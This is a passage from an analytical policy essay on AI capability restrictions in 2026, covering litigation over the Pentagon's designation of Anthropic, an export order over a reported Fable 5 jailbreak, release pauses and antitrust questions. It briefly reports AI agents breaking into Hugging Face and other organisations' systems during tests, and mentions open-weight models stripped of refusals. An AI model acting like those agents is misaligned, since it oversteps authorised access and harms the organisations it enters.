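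The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and each has a point. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was about a contract term. If Anthropic had accepted it, the company would probably have kept its contracts however many critical essays Amodei had written, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Anthropic's refusal explains only why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, not why Hegseth tried to stop boot makers from buying it or why his announcement dwelt on the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Of the two courts, only Lin's was ruling on those broader measures.

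### A choice for the next supplier

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could apply to much more than autonomous weapons. If it doesn't matter why a supplier limits its product, a cyber filter on a model the government buys might also count as manipulation. Officials would still have to find that the filter created a significant risk to national security and that no milder measure would do, but in Anthropic's case the court accepted both findings even though the Pentagon could have ended the contract.

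Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would make a logistics company a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

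The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse because it believes the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

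### Agencies and contractors in the middle

The ban first affected civil servants whose work had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. Within days the Treasury was ending its use of Claude, the federal personnel office had blocked it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to authorise it. Staff at the State Department were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Lin's March injunction stopped most of this.

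Defence contractors are still affected because the designation under the 2018 law remains. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises them to treat it as an active requirement. A contractor may have to find out where it uses Claude in government work, report this to the government and stop if told to. If an aircraft maker's engineers use Claude to write test software for a fighter jet, that is clearly part of the contract, while its payroll department's use probably isn't, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects such questions to be decided case by case. A cautious company could drop Claude altogether, which would give Hegseth much of what Lin had ruled unlawful.

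In its California lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that if the measures came back into force, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. According to Northern District of California records, the government offered nothing to rebut this estimate.

Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. On 7 April, about a month after the designation, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Lin thought the government couldn't seriously regard a company as a saboteur and also want its most powerful model. The D.C. Circuit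 was less troubled and described the cooperation as limited. The agencies that needed Mythos may not have shared Hegseth's view.

### The June order

The second dispute was much shorter. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), it told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, although, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, the letter didn't demand a general shutdown.

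The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of them may well have been people who could have helped to repair the safeguards.

The government cited national security, but The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that officials gave Anthropic no specific details of their concern. According to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. This was the Amazon researchers' finding, which Anthropic later said much weaker models could match.

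Officials may have had good reason to keep the details from the public, since describing a working jailbreak tells attackers how to use it. But that reason did not apply to Anthropic, the only organisation able to fix the vulnerability.

Nationality was also an odd basis for the restriction. If Fable's safeguards could fail, they could fail for an American criminal as easily as for a foreign one, and a Canadian nurse using Fable to plan her shifts posed no danger to anyone. The government probably used the legal power it had. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they offer no obvious way to keep it from dangerous people in general. They make more sense if the government feared foreign governments, which have the money and staff to make the most of a jailbreak, although foreign intelligence services are also better than most at posing as Americans.

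### How the models came back

Anthropic restored part of the service on 26 June, and the government lifted the order around 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained its stricter cyber filter. It is unclear whether the government required the filter or Anthropic offered it as the quickest way to get its model back in service.

Foreign customers learned that they could lose a tool overnight through no fault of their own, the risk Woodward and Rogoyski want countries to guard against. A hospital in Leeds that had built a service on Fable 5, for example, would have had no warning and nobody in its own government to complain to. American customers also lost Fable 5, but they elect the government that the responsible officials answer to.

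Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A developer that had one could obey a similar order without shutting down for Americans. But it would have to collect passports or other proof from millions of ordinary users, which Anthropic has so far asked only of people applying for special access. Such checks might also make the government more willing to cut off foreigners, because doing so would disrupt American users less.

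### Requests and voluntary reviews

The government also influenced releases less formally. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI agreed but objected to making this permanent. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, addressed voluntary government review of AI models.

A developer can in theory refuse a government request or a voluntary review, but it may find that difficult if the same government is a large customer and can stop it from serving foreigners. Informal requests can also be harder for outsiders to examine than formal orders, which usually come with a document that can be challenged. If a company limits its own model because an official asked, the limit looks to outsiders like any other decision by a private firm, and neither party has to defend it in court.

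Still, the informal approach is quick, lets the government look at a model before the public has it, and makes mistakes easier to undo. OpenAI's position therefore seems sensible. A short limited release can give officials time to test a model, but if every release worked this way, companies and customers would need to know how long the limits last and what a developer must do to end them.

### Loosening a limit and tightening one

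The Pentagon never got Anthropic to give up its two limits. It could exclude the company and buy from OpenAI, but it couldn't get Claude on its own terms unless Anthropic agreed or the government used the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to do but didn't. However, the limits now applied to a model that the Pentagon was removing from its systems, and they didn't stop the military from using another company's model for the same purposes.

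Anthropic had decided that Fable 5's safeguards were good enough for a public release, but in June it reversed that decision within hours of receiving a single letter. A government can tighten a restriction more easily than it can loosen one, because a company can comply by switching something off. Loosening a restriction may require the company to sign a contract or train a different model, and the government has to trust the result. This suggests that a developer's decision to withhold a capability will usually survive government pressure better than a decision to release it.

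Anthropic was more willing to let the government block a release than to let it loosen the company's own limits. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes the company as saying during the June suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two positions are consistent, because banning the sale of a drug is quite different from ordering a chemist to sell it. Critics might still notice that the company accepts being overruled when the state is more cautious than it is, and resists when the state is less cautious.

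The June order fell well short of that standard. Before it arrived, Anthropic had published a system card describing Fable's safeguards, the tests behind them and most of the reasons for them. The government overrode Anthropic's judgement with a letter that, by the company's account, didn't explain what was wrong. Anthropic's own record was flawed, given its hidden limit on AI development work, but users could at least read about that limit and object to it.

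The Pentagon's reasoning looks no better, since its conclusion was announced on social media and a memo was written afterwards. But public control did offer a way to force the reasons into the open. Because Anthropic could sue, the government had to hand over Michael's memo and defend it, and it abandoned its main claim when the evidence went against it. Four judges issued written decisions or joined an opinion, and they disagreed in public. By contrast, a biologist whom Fable 5 turns away can't make Anthropic produce the emails in which it decided how broad the filter should be.

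That advantage helps only if there is time to use it. Lin took less than three weeks to suspend the Pentagon's measures and more than five months to rule on them fully. The June order lasted about 18 days.

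## Whether one developer's restriction changes what others can do

When one developer restricts a model, users who are refused may switch to another model, and rival developers may build a model with the same ability and sell it without the restriction. Both responses make the restriction less effective. Rivals may also copy the restriction, which makes it more effective.

### A rough formula for the harm averted

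The following formula combines these effects. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published study.

harm averted = H × d × s × T

H is the harm misusers would do each month if the developer released the model without the restriction. d is the share of misusers who depend on this developer, and s is the share of those who find no adequate substitute. T is the number of months until an equally capable model is freely available, after which the restriction prevents no further harm.

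To take invented figures, suppose that H is $10 million, that half of the misusers depend on this developer, and that 40% of those find no adequate substitute. The restriction then prevents $10 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = $2 million of harm a month. Suppose it also costs legitimate users $1.5 million a month in lost or slower work, even after they have used other models where they can.

| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
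|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $8 million | $14 million |
| Loss to legitimate users if the restriction ends when an equal model appears | $6 million | $10.5 million |
| Loss to legitimate users if the restriction lasts a year | $12 million | $14.25 million |

The last row covers the case where half of the monthly loss continues after the equal model appears, for example because some employers won't let their staff switch.

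If the developer lifts the restriction as soon as an equally capable model appears, a longer lag increases the harm averted and the loss to legitimate users in the same proportion, so the lag doesn't affect whether the restriction is worthwhile. With these numbers, it is worthwhile if more than 30% of the dependent misusers find no adequate substitute. The lag matters a lot if the developer is slow to lift the restriction. With a 4-month lag, a year-long restriction costs legitimate users $12 million and prevents only $8 million of harm. Developers should therefore say in advance what would end a restriction.

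The formula leaves out what defenders do with the extra time. If they fix flaws during the lag, as Project Glasswing's members did, some of the benefit lasts after an equally capable model appears. Averages can also mislead. Average harm of $10 million a month could mean steady fraud or a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of a $10 billion attack, and people may reasonably accept bigger losses to avoid the risk of the attack than to avoid the fraud.

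### How long the lag is

A Mozilla report from September 2026 put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In November, Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

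The two estimates cover different sets of models, and neither source is neutral. Mozilla promotes open-source software, and Amodei was arguing that American developers had room to slow down.

Both are also estimates of general ability, and the lag for one dangerous skill can be quite different. In July, less than four months after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the open-weight Kimi K3 was still clearly worse at hacking, so the lag for the hardest attacks was longer than that. There was apparently no lag for the simple demonstration that led to the June export controls.

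An open-weight model's safeguards do little to lengthen the lag, because people can download many versions with the refusals removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, but lets it answer questions it would have refused. It's possible that nobody has checked whether those answers are right, which is slightly reassuring.

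The gap in quality may shrink as AI advances. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will gradually approach the performance of the best ones. They start from an existing formula that relates a model's error in predicting text, L, to the computing power used to train it, C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L cannot fall below 1.7, however much computing is used. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the part of L above 1.7 by about 30%, so the gains keep getting smaller. The researchers assume that, with better chips and methods, a dollar buys about 3.9 times as much effective computing for training each year. All developers benefit, but the leading developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, while a small one keeps spending $1,000. With these figures, the leader's advantage in L peaks at about 0.20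 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 by the tenth year.

The small developer's lag in months keeps growing, though, even as the difference in quality shrinks. By the same arithmetic, it needs almost ten years to reach the level that the leader reached in five. In the formula for harm averted, T would rise but s would fall, because more misusers would find the cheaper model adequate.

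The evidence for this convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had been getting closer to the best ones, but when they compared models by size, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They are also unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn new skills by trial and error instead of imitating human text. Hacking is also a contest, so even a small advantage can decide the result.

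### Skill, tools and the typical attacker

Attackers also need expertise and software of their own, which a developer can't restrict. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much these can contribute. They had a very small open-weight model look for nine flaws they had planted in a short program. A system that combined the model with conventional testing tools, which the researchers had built and tuned, found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws.

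The researchers conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient, because much of an attacker's ability can come from the system around the model. This is sensible, but their experiment supports only part of it. They had improved their tools over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they admit that the perfect score is little evidence of how the tools would perform on other software. They also didn't try a larger model, so they don't claim that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

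Riegler and colleagues largely accept that a restriction still stops the typical attacker, because few people can build such a system. But they argue that policy on AI hacking is aimed mainly at state-linked groups, organised criminals and other persistent attackers, who already have the expertise. They add that such tools become easy to get once somebody publishes them.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on who does most of the harm. Suppose 95 of 100 misusers are amateurs who would together do 10% of the harm, and none of them finds a substitute. The other five are professional groups, and only one of them, which would do 18% of the harm, finds no substitute. The restriction then stops 96 of the 100 misusers but only 28% of the harm, just below the 30% needed in the earlier example. A developer that counts blocked accounts could easily overestimate how well its restriction works.

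Riegler and colleagues also give a good argument for restrictions. A developer's tests show only what its own staff could get a model to do, and outsiders with better tools may get more out of it. If a developer can't tell how dangerous its model could become when others use it, limiting access is a reasonable precaution, especially before it publishes the weights.

### The most optimistic developer decides

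Closed rivals can catch up much faster than open-weight ones. On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK AISI published its results for another developer's frontier model. That model scored 71.4% on expert hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's restriction did not apply to this model, so whether criminals could use it depended on its own developer.

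In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of situation the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether the action would do more good than harm. Even if they all mean well, some will underestimate the danger, and only one of them has to act for everyone to be affected. With GPT-2, for example, one student decided against publishing his copy, but two others published theirs.

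Suppose that five developers have equally capable models and that each independently has a 10% chance of releasing its model without restrictions. The chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one does is about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

The calculation assumes that developers decide independently, but they read the same test results, hire from the same pool of researchers and hear from the same government. If all five always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 10%. Competition can raise the chance, because a developer that expects a rival to release anyway has less reason to hold back. If this doubled each developer's chance of releasing to 20%, the chance of at least one release would rise to about 67%.

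Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued that someone in this position should take into account that others who could act have chosen not to. To do that, a developer has to know what capabilities its rivals have and why they are holding back. OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

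OpenAI proposes common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity figures, from which rivals could tell roughly how advanced its models are, although a general measure can't show whether a model is good at hacking. Shared limits would also give companies a reason to agree on who may compete. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that the companies shouldn't be allowed to form "a safety cartel".

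### Do rivals copy restrictions?

Anthropic's strategy partly depends on imitation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and competitors then feel pressure to adopt it. In recruitment, for example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

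Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice mainly to fit in, which would mislead the companies that hear about it.

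The clearest case of imitation concerns outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI publicly responded by promising to match it, so there is little doubt that Anthropic's offer prompted the promise. But according to thezvi, the laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

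It is harder to tell why rivals restricted their own models.

| Step in 2026 | What may have prompted it |
|---|---|
| 7 April: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability |
| 7 May: OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber by invitation | Anthropic's example, or similar test results |
| Mid-2026: OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol | A request from the US government |
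| September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra but holds back its strongest cyber functions | Its own risk rating, after the attack on Hugging Face |
| 30 September: Google announces Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at first | Test incidents, rivals' examples or political pressure |

OpenAI had already limited biology answers as a precaution in 2025, so it didn't need Anthropic to give it the idea of restricting a model, even though the timing of its May launch, a month after Anthropic's, suggests imitation. Two companies that find similar abilities in their models may well restrict them independently.

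Google took this step at the end of September. On 18 September it had disclosed that Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had limited Astra earlier that month, and the White House and leading developers had agreed to a voluntary safety accord on 29 September. Any of these events could have influenced Google, and the dates alone can't show which did.

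Other large developers don't appear to have copied Fable 5's limit on AI development work. Restricting help with hacking protects a developer from blame for an attack, while restricting help with AI research mostly frustrates customers. So Amodei's mechanism probably works best for practices that companies already have other reasons to adopt.

A restriction can help a lot even if only some other developers copy it. If four of the five developers in the earlier example cut their chance of an unrestricted release from 10% to 2%, and the fifth stayed at 10%, the chance of at least one release would fall from 41% to about 17%. Most of the remaining risk would come from the fifth developer.

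### What a pause can achieve alone

Some developers have gone beyond restricting models and delayed building or releasing them. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

One company's pause can delay a new ability by no more than its lead over its nearest rival, and a company with no lead can't delay it at all. Suppose Anthropic would finish a new model on 1 July and its nearest rival would finish an equal one on 1 October. If Anthropic waits six weeks, nobody has such a model until mid-August. If it waits six months, the rival still finishes on 1 October.

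But a pause also reduces the risk that a company's own model will be stolen or misbehave, whatever the company's rivals do. The February condition makes sense as a rule for slowing the field, but it is much harder to defend as a rule for when to use an unsafe model, because Claude could harm a customer however far behind Google was.

In October Amodei defended Anthropic by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The claim is plausible because another developer quickly matched Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests. Still, Anthropic had paying partners for part of that time, so it lost less than it would have in a complete halt.

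In September, OpenAI also temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to improve safety and security, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour.

The company's statement two months later mentions the September pause but gives no release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. On 24 November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that many employees considered too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak's account of the report doesn't say whether GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases.

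### Six weeks and fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January.

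Anthropic is using the delay to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

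Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gives up about half of it. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of his estimate of the Chinese lag. Rivals can continue at full speed, so the delay slows the field only if Anthropic is ahead or other developers delay too.

Tech Trenches makes the fair point that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody else saw the original schedule. It also found that the announcement wasn't entirely new, because Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The post accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Fable 5.2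 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but this is poor evidence of what the delay cost, because a major index provider was adding the shares that day and funds that track its indexes had to buy them. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls to slow down came at a suspicious time, just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and their business.

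Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today describes a narrower hold on some models until the company gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Its account fits better with the November launches.

Anthropic's other new commitment is to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

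Anthropic's CEO thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. If frontier models finish training about that often, Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers roughly a fifth of the time between them, and a 60-day wait would cover most of it. Anthropic may be unwilling to accept the longer wait while its rivals have none, but it says it may lengthen its own over time.

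### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it. In November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Yeni Şafak.

The incidents of 2026 support the spokesperson's claim. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. No customer had asked for these attacks, so filters on public products and checks on users' identities couldn't have stopped them. The formula for harm averted also leaves out this kind of harm, because it counts only harm caused by misusers.

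Internal use can also widen the gap between a developer and everyone else. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI. If a company withholds its best model from customers but uses it to build the next one, the public loses the model's benefits while the developer gets further ahead. Other developers can't see the withheld model, so they may underestimate how fast the field is moving.

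Anthropic has placed some restrictions on its own staff. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Global News, and a 14-day wait limits what researchers may do with a new one. The wait is hard to enforce because Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research. Teaching a model to find its own mistakes, for example, makes it both safer and more capable. METR's evaluators would be well placed to check such decisions if Anthropic gave them enough access.

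## Whether a private restriction is a form of public policy

When a developer stops its model from helping with a subject, the decision can benefit or harm people who never agreed to the developer's terms. People would expect a public authority that made such a rule to give reasons and hear appeals. They don't usually expect this of a company choosing what to sell, and they disagree about whether a capability restriction is more like a public rule or a product decision.

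### A product decision, a rule or a stopgap

On one view, a restriction is an ordinary product decision, like a locksmith's refusal to teach lock-picking. The developer built the model, knows it best and may face lawsuits over its misuse. Customers who dislike the restriction can go to a competitor, which has a commercial incentive to offer what the first company won't. Forcing a company to provide an ability it considers dangerous would also be much more intrusive than letting it decline. Even Nathan Lambert, who objected strongly to Fable 5's hidden limit, accepted that Anthropic could openly filter biology and cybersecurity.

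Others regard restrictions as rule-making, because there are few suppliers and outsiders bear many of the effects. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models through programming interfaces in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If all three blocked the same task, most business customers would have to change supplier to get it done. If the block delayed a hospital patient's treatment or led to the theft of their records, the patient could not change supplier, because they are not a customer.

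Ramzanali and Rajan also answer the point about competitors. They argue that although companies may keep overtaking one another, each leader can behave like a monopolist for a few months, which they call a "serial monopoly". Anthropic's lead with Claude Mythos Preview was short, for example, but while it lasted the company decided which software makers could use the model to find flaws in their software.

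The third view is that restrictions are a stopgap. A developer may learn in a week of testing that its model can break into hospital computers, while a legislature may take years to respond. Only the developer is in a position to decide in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei made a similar point about speed in June, when he contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with slow-moving legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled. This defence works best for a developer that supports a law to replace its own rule, but it sets no deadline, so the restriction can last as long as there is no law.

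Each view fits some restrictions better than others. A company that won't let its chatbot write horoscopes has made a product decision, but the choice of which banks get to repair their software first is much harder to describe that way.

### What online platforms' rules can teach

Legal scholars debated a similar question about social media. For *The New Governors* (2018), Kate Klonick interviewed people who had written and applied the rules at companies such as Facebook and YouTube. Facebook's moderators had started with about a page of instructions, which amounted to removing whatever felt wrong. As the site grew, the company wrote detailed rules, trained people to apply them and let some users appeal. Klonick thought the result resembled a legal system, and she worried that these private governors answered to their users only indirectly.

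Anthropic's biology filter developed in a similar way over one summer, from a near-total block to detailed rules with exemptions and a verification programme.

The comparison with social networks has limits. People find it hard to leave a social network because their friends are on it, whereas an engineer can replace one model with another in an afternoon if the second is good enough. Much of what models do also isn't speech in the ordinary sense. When a model refuses to look for flaws in a clinic's booking system, the main harm is that the flaws remain.

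Moderation and refusal also differ in what the user loses. A moderator removes something a person has already written and can usually post elsewhere, whereas a refused request leaves the person with nothing to post. SpeechMap is a project that measures what models refuse to discuss. Its paper *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* builds on the work of the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who uses the term "digital prior restraint" for governments pressing private companies to block speech. SpeechMap argues that AI filters act even earlier, while a person is still composing. It accepts that people can write without a model's help, but compares the extra effort to a tax on certain topics.

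So far the restriction seems to have had little effect on the model's answers. When SpeechMap tested Fable 5 after its return in July, only a small fraction of the answers had changed. SpeechMap, which wrote its essay with help from Fable 5, considers the secrecy of the process more important than the size of the change.

European law also protects people more clearly when a platform removes their post than when a chatbot declines to answer. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell the user why it removed the post and to offer a way to complain. Lawmakers wrote these duties for material that users publish, and it isn't clear that they cover a chatbot's refusals.

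### When a product decision becomes policy

A firm engages in private policy-setting when it makes rules that affect outsiders much as a public rule would. Four factors help to identify it: how many people a restriction affects, whether good substitutes exist, whether the affected people had a say, and whether they can leave. A restriction works much like a law if it affects millions of people who have no alternative, had no say and cannot leave, but not if it inconveniences a few customers who can quickly switch.

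A restriction can be private policy-setting and still be legitimate. Six further tests help assess its legitimacy: whether the developer gave notice, whether it gave reasons, whether people can appeal, whether outsiders review the decision, whether the developer has a conflict of interest, and whether a public body can overrule the decision. The table applies all ten tests to the main cases, though many of the entries are matters of judgement.

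| Test | GPT-2 | Fable 5's biology filter | Mythos Preview | Cyber filters | Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Mostly researchers | Scientists, patients | Anyone who relies on software | Security staff and the people they protect | A few AI developers | The military, people under surveillance |
| Substitutes | Copies within months | Weaker models | None at first | Good for simple work, poor for the hardest | Other models | Other suppliers |
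| A say | Little | Experts commented, later | Little | Little | None | Yes, by negotiation |
| A way out | Build a copy | Switch, at a loss | None for the public | Switch, at a loss | Only for users who knew | Switch supplier |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few members' names | Yes | One passage in a long document | Yes, in the contract |
| Reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not for each choice of member | Yes | Brief | Yes |
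| Appeal | None | Verified access, later | Ask again | Verified access | None | Renegotiate |
| Outside review | Partners chosen by OpenAI | Expert comments | Tests of the model, not of who got it | US officials, for some applicants | None known | Courts, but only of the government's response |
| Conflict of interest | Publicity | Own biology research | Some partners sell Claude | Sells security tools | Rivals are the target | Slight |
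| Public power to overrule | Not used | Not used | Not used | Used in June, to tighten | Not used | Tried, without success |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of private policy-setting. Anthropic's choice of who got access affected almost everyone who uses a computer, but ordinary users had no part in it. Anthropic explained the restriction fairly well, but not how it chose among applicants.

Fable's hidden limit on AI development affected far fewer people than the biology filter, so it was hardly public policy, but it is the least legitimate restriction. Making the limit visible fixed the lack of notice but did not remove the conflict of interest. The biology filter became easier to defend once scientists could apply for access.

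The limits on military use look least like policy-setting from the customer's side, because the Pentagon knew about them, negotiated over them and could buy from OpenAI instead. People the military might put under surveillance took no part in those negotiations, but in this case the restriction protected them.

### Refusing to sell to a rival

American competition law mostly lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for companies trying to create or keep a monopoly. Even a monopolist's refusal to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal (Brookings, *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?*, 2026).

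In the best-known case on the other side, a company that owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, which the two had sold for years. It also refused to sell the rival lift tickets, even at full price. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, largely because it had given up sales to hurt its rival, without a good business reason. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as near the outer limit of antitrust liability.

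Anthropic's treatment of the programming tool Windsurf partly resembles the Aspen case, because Anthropic also cut off an existing paying customer. But a 40% market share probably isn't a monopoly, since courts seldom find one below 50%. Anthropic could also cite its shortage of computing capacity as a reason. A lawsuit over Windsurf would probably have failed, and one over Fable's limit on AI development would face the same problem of proving a monopoly. No court appears to have ruled on whether a capability restriction breaks competition law.

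Antitrust law is stricter when competitors agree on a restriction than when one company adopts it alone. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed among themselves to withhold a capability, or to slow down, could face a similar objection. Technical safety standards are easier to justify. Congress could also protect an agreement by law, which gives companies a practical reason to want the government involved.

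### Whether a refusal is protected speech

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a biologist whose request Claude refuses has no free-speech claim against Anthropic. A developer might invoke the amendment itself if a state ordered its model to answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own rules. A developer could argue that deciding what its model will discuss is the same kind of editorial judgement.

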